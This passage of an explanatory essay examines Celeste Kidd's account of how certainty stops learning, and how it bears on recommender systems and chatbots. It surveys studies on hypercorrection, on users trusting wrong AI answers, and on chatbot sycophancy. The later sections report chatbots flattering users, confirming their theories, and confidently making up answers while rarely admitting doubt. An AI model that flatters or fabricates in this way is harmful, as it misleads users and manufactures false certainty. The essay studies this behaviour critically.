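One explanation is that people pay more attention to a correction when it surprises them, as when someone who is sure that Toronto is the capital of Canada learns that it is Ottawa. By contrast, Metcalfe told Scientific American, someone who guesses without much confidence that heated amethyst turns blue is unlikely to remember that it turns yellow. To test this explanation, Butterfield and Metcalfe played soft tones while people read corrections. People missed more tones when they had been confident in the error being corrected, which suggests that the correction had taken up their attention.

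Prior knowledge also contributes. People tend to make confident errors on subjects they know something about, where the right answer is often already familiar. When Butterfield and Metcalfe controlled for how easy the questions were, the link between confidence and correction was weak (a correlation of 0.11) but did not disappear.

Other researchers have repeatedly found the hypercorrection effect. The dissertation *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) reports that it does not depend on trick questions and that delaying the correction does not weaken it. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) reports the effect among college students in a horticulture course. *How does error correction occur during lexical learning?* (Iwaki, Takahashi and Kaneko, 2024) reports it for the pronunciation of Japanese idioms, but only when people could still recall their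 original mistake.

This evidence counts strongly against the idea that nothing can change the mind of someone who is certain. It does less damage to the rest of Kidd's account, because the experimenters supplied the right answer and participants had little reason to doubt it. If an answer key provides 999 to 1 evidence against a belief, even someone who was 95 percent sure of it should drop to about 2 percent. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on testing, concludes that only telling people whether they were right or wrong does little to help them learn, and that they need to see the correct answer. The gardener has nobody to supply the correct answer, and she won't find it herself if she has stopped looking.

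Being ready to replace an answer is also not the same as judging well whether the new one is true. In *Memory and truth*, the more confident people had been in a wrong answer, the more likely they were to give the right answer later, after seeing it. But when the experimenters showed them a false answer instead, greater confidence in the original error also made them more likely to give that false answer later. The correlations with confidence were 0.26 for true answers and 0.40 for false ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This kind of test measures what people remember and give as an answer, which may not be what they believe.

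Corrections of confident errors may not last. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) tested people on science questions and found that a week later they were still more likely to have corrected their confident errors than their less confident ones, but some of the confident errors had returned. Correcting an answer also need not make a person less overconfident in general. *Inverse Hypercorrection of Metacognitive Errors* describes an experiment in which people predicted which word would follow a picture, and they adjusted their confidence more after being too unsure than after being too sure.

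Wade and Kidd's excluded trials could help connect these findings to curiosity. Participants gave a curiosity rating for each of the 1,093 confident wrong guesses, then saw the right answer and took a surprise test on the same questions. Analyzing these trials could show whether people readily corrected their confident mistakes, and whether those who had been more curious did so more often.

Results from politics are closer to Kidd's view. *Misperceptions are much harder to correct* (2022), a London School of Economics blog post, describes a survey in which some participants were told that 80 to 95 percent of 1,000 fictional respondents had rejected five false statements. This correction was much less effective for people who overestimated their political knowledge. However, a survey majority is weaker evidence than an answer key, and overconfident people may have started out surer of the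 false statements. Some of their resistance could therefore come from updating correctly on beliefs they held too firmly.

Even on contested subjects, people's beliefs are not generally fixed. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue that corrections work, disputing a meta-analysis of 75 studies which concluded that attempts to correct misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful. However, an average effect does not measure how far the most certain participants moved.

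## What Kidd concludes about chatbots and recommender systems

In December 2019, Kidd gave the opening keynote, *How to Know*, at NeurIPS, the largest annual conference on AI research. She discussed her laboratory's experiments and then the software that chooses what people see online. *The AI Community Needs to Take Responsibility for its Technology* quotes her as telling the audience, "There's no such thing as a neutral platform." According to VentureBeat's *Top minds in machine learning predict where AI is going in 2020*, she warned that recommender systems built to maximize engagement can strongly affect how people form beliefs.

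Kidd's account of learning helps explain why she rejects neutrality. Nobody can watch every video on a subject, so a system that puts some videos first influences what people learn before they lose interest, even if its makers have no opinion on the subject. She told VentureBeat that she had heard many people defend themselves by saying they are not "the moderator of truth", which she called a dishonest stance.

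### A run of agreeing videos

Suppose the gardener had started with an open mind and searched for videos about coffee grounds and slugs. The first five all recommend coffee grounds. If she treats each video as independent evidence that doubles the odds that coffee grounds work, her odds rise from even to 32 to 1, or about 97 percent. Five equally good videos on the other side would bring her back to 50 percent. An ideal learner who watched all ten would end up at 50 percent in any order. But if the gardener feels certain after five videos and stops, the order determines what she believes.

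She may also be wrong to treat the videos as independent. If the system picked the second because she had watched the first to the end, their agreement partly reflects her viewing habits and is weaker evidence about slugs.

The daxxy experiments support this scenario only indirectly, because participants made guesses and were told truthfully whether they were right, whereas someone watching videos makes no guesses and hears only that other people agree. Orticio and colleagues' experiments on popularity are a closer match, but the effect on belief was small. However, participants saw a single figure for each belief, which may have less effect than a series of persuasive videos.

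Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues tested the effects of recommendations directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people used a video site that resembled YouTube, and the researchers varied whether its recommendations were balanced or slanted. Slanted recommendations had little effect on people's opinions about policy.

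This counts against the idea that a short run of one-sided videos readily changes people's minds. But Kidd's account suggests that people are easiest to influence before they have made up their minds, and many participants probably already had political opinions. The exposure was also brief, and people can become more certain of an opinion, or less willing to hear the other side, without changing the opinion itself.

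### The argument about chatbots

Kidd extended her warning to chatbots in the 2023 *Science* article, which she wrote with Abeba Birhane, a researcher then at the Mozilla Foundation. They also warned that AI models pass on stereotypes, that repetition strengthens false beliefs, and that models' mistakes enter the training data of later models. Their argument about certainty has four steps:

1. People ask a chatbot questions when they are uncertain, which is also when they are easiest to influence.
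2. The chatbot gives a fluent, confident answer, which settles the matter even if it is wrong.
3. Having received an answer, people become less curious.
4. They give later evidence less weight, so the mistake is hard to correct.

A chatbot gives a single answer where a recommender system shows a run of videos. Kidd and Birhane think people need less information to reach the threshold of certainty when it comes from a source that seems confident and knowledgeable. They cite a 2001 study in which children learned better from someone who claimed to know the subject than from someone who did not. The study supports their point about confident sources, but it did not test chatbots.

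Kidd and Birhane cite no study for the claim that people turn to chatbots when they are uncertain. The claim is plausible for factual questions, but people also ask chatbots about things they already have a view on, such as whether they were right in an argument.

They cite the 2018 daxxy paper for the claims about curiosity and later evidence, but it supports neither. Martí and colleagues measured certainty and accuracy, not curiosity, and did not test whether people who had become certain gave new evidence less weight. A chatbot's answer also differs from the feedback in the daxxy experiments, which told participants whether their guesses were right. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually hasn't made a guess, and nobody tells her whether the chatbot is right.

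Kidd and Birhane cite Wade and Kidd's 2019 trivia study to support the claim that a wrong answer will be hard to correct. Participants in that study rated their curiosity before they saw the answers, and all the answers were true. The study therefore could not show what happens when people receive a false answer and are later corrected.

Other research supports parts of the argument. Baer and Kidd report that adults' stated certainty predicts whether they look for information and whether they change their beliefs. In Metcalfe and colleagues' experiments, people largely lost curiosity about an answer once they learned it was right, but became more curious when they saw a conflicting answer. The hypercorrection effect also shows that people can correct confident mistakes.

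### When the chatbot is wrong

The best recent evidence on whether a wrong AI answer settles a question for people comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

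In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could ask the AI for advice declined 6 percent. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the rate fell from 35 percent without AI to 1 percent with it.

Only one of the experiments, with 812 people, measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28 percent of the questions right, so as a group their confidence closely matched their accuracy. People who could ask the AI had an average confidence of 75.9 but got only 10 percent right.

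Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants could not have been sensibly relying on a good tool, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to make the AI fail. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films might reasonably be 75 percent sure of its answer. The experiment supports Kidd's claim that a wrong answer can remove uncertainty, whether or not the participants were unreasonable.

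People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In the same experiment, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for participants with no money at stake, and their accuracy was 17 percent rather than 10 percent. Their confidence was nearly the same, at 73.5.

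Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found something similar with logic puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reports that people got about 46 percent of the puzzles right on their own. With access to a chatbot, they got 71 percent right when its advice was correct and about 31 percent when it was wrong. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about 80 percent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even when its advice was wrong.

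In a further experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave half of them a 20-cent bonus and told them immediately whether each answer was right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20 to 42 percent. The feedback may have helped people notice that the chatbot was unreliable, but the experiment could not separate its effect from that of the bonus.

These experiments cover the early part of Kidd and Birhane's argument. They show that people accept wrong answers and feel more certain of them, but they did not measure whether people then lost interest in the question or resisted correction.

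### Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot can also make people certain by agreeing with what they already think, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how sycophancy could mislead even someone who reasons well. This happens when the chatbot picks examples that fit the user's theory and the user assumes they are typical of the world.

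Suppose a user wants to discover a rule for picking three numbers from 1 to 20. The actual rule is that the numbers must go up, but she suspects that they must be consecutive even numbers. Of the 1,140 possible sets of three rising numbers, only eight are consecutive even numbers. If the chatbot picks at random from all 1,140, its first example will refute her theory more than 99 percent of the time.

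If the chatbot instead picks examples that fit her theory, such as 8, 10 and 12, she will never see anything that counts against it. She will also have reason to take each example as strong support, because those three numbers have a 1 in 8 chance of coming up if her theory is right, but only a 1 in 1,140 chance if any rising numbers will do. One example therefore multiplies the odds of her theory over the true rule by about 143. If these are the only two rules she considers, two such examples will raise her confidence in her theory from 1 percent to over 99 percent. Her reasoning is correct except for her assumption about how the chatbot chose the examples.

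The researchers tested this prediction by having people interact with chatbots. A chatbot with no special instructions behaved indistinguishably from one told to confirm the user's theory. The researchers conclude that sycophancy can "manufacture certainty where there should be doubt". Of the chatbot experiments here, this one comes closest to Kidd's claim that a few confirming results can make people certain of a wrong idea.

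Flattery has a similar effect in personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 804 people read about a hypothetical dispute and then saw an AI response that either took their side or reflected what most people thought. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who received flattering responses rated themselves as more in the right than those who didn't, by about 62 percent in the hypothetical disputes and 25 percent in the real ones. Neither experiment separates the effect of flattery from the effect of the other chatbot making people doubt themselves.

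### When chatbots argue back

Chatbots can also weaken beliefs that people already hold. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

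This result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Kidd's claim that people who are certain rarely revise their beliefs. The chatbot could respond to each person's own reasons, which a general correction cannot do. But the researchers brought the counterarguments to people who might never have looked for them, so the result does not settle Kidd's other concern, that people who are certain stop looking for evidence. The participants also already held a belief, while Kidd and Birhane are more concerned about someone who has no view yet and asks a chatbot what is true.

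### Kidd's remedies

Kidd and Birhane want independent audits of AI models to cover the people who use them as well as the models' mistakes. Auditors would measure how knowledgeable users think a model is and how much they trust its answers. Kidd and Birhane hope these measurements would help predict how much a model will distort people's beliefs.

A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes can still produce more false beliefs. Suppose one chatbot is wrong 2 percent of the time and users believe 90 percent of its wrong answers, while another is wrong 5 percent of the time and users believe 30 percent of its wrong answers. The first would produce 18 false beliefs per 1,000 answers and the second 15. Researchers can measure something close to the share of wrong answers that users believe. Shaw and Nave, for example, found that people followed wrong advice about 80 percent of the time. Trust ratings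 alone would be less informative, since people may say they distrust a chatbot and still use its answers.

Kidd and Birhane's argument suggests that displays of uncertainty would help, although their list of remedies does not include them. They point out that people signal doubt by hesitating, correcting themselves or saying "I think", and they wrote in 2023 that generative models could neither represent uncertainty nor communicate its absence. That claim is too strong for current chatbots, which can say they are unsure, give a probability when asked or decline to answer.

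Chatbots often fail to express doubt when they should. Marcoccia and colleagues call AI models "notoriously reluctant to admit uncertainty". They report that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up answers to their film questions, as did the weaker model in their experiments, though newer models have since come out. Expressing doubt would help only if chatbots did it more when they were more likely to be wrong, because a chatbot that hedged every answer would give users no idea which ones to check.

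Kidd and Birhane call research on children an especially high priority because, they argue, children know less and are more inclined to treat technology like a person. They do not rely on the common belief that children are more curious than adults, and Kidd told Imbue that she does not think anyone knows whether that is true.

*Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) reports two experiments with 122 children aged four to seven. Children who had heard some plainly false statements gathered more evidence before judging a new claim than children who had heard only true ones, and their checking increased with the number of false statements they had heard.

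This suggests that children might check a chatbot's answers more often after catching it making obvious mistakes. If a chatbot is nearly always right, they could check less often and be less prepared for its occasional errors. But the children in the experiments could recognize the false statements, whereas a chatbot's mistakes may be hard to spot for someone who doesn't already know the answer. In a 2025 study, Kidd, Rania Abdelghani and other colleagues examined how well middle school students asked questions and evaluated the answers when they used ChatGPT for science investigations. Students would need these skills to catch such mistakes.
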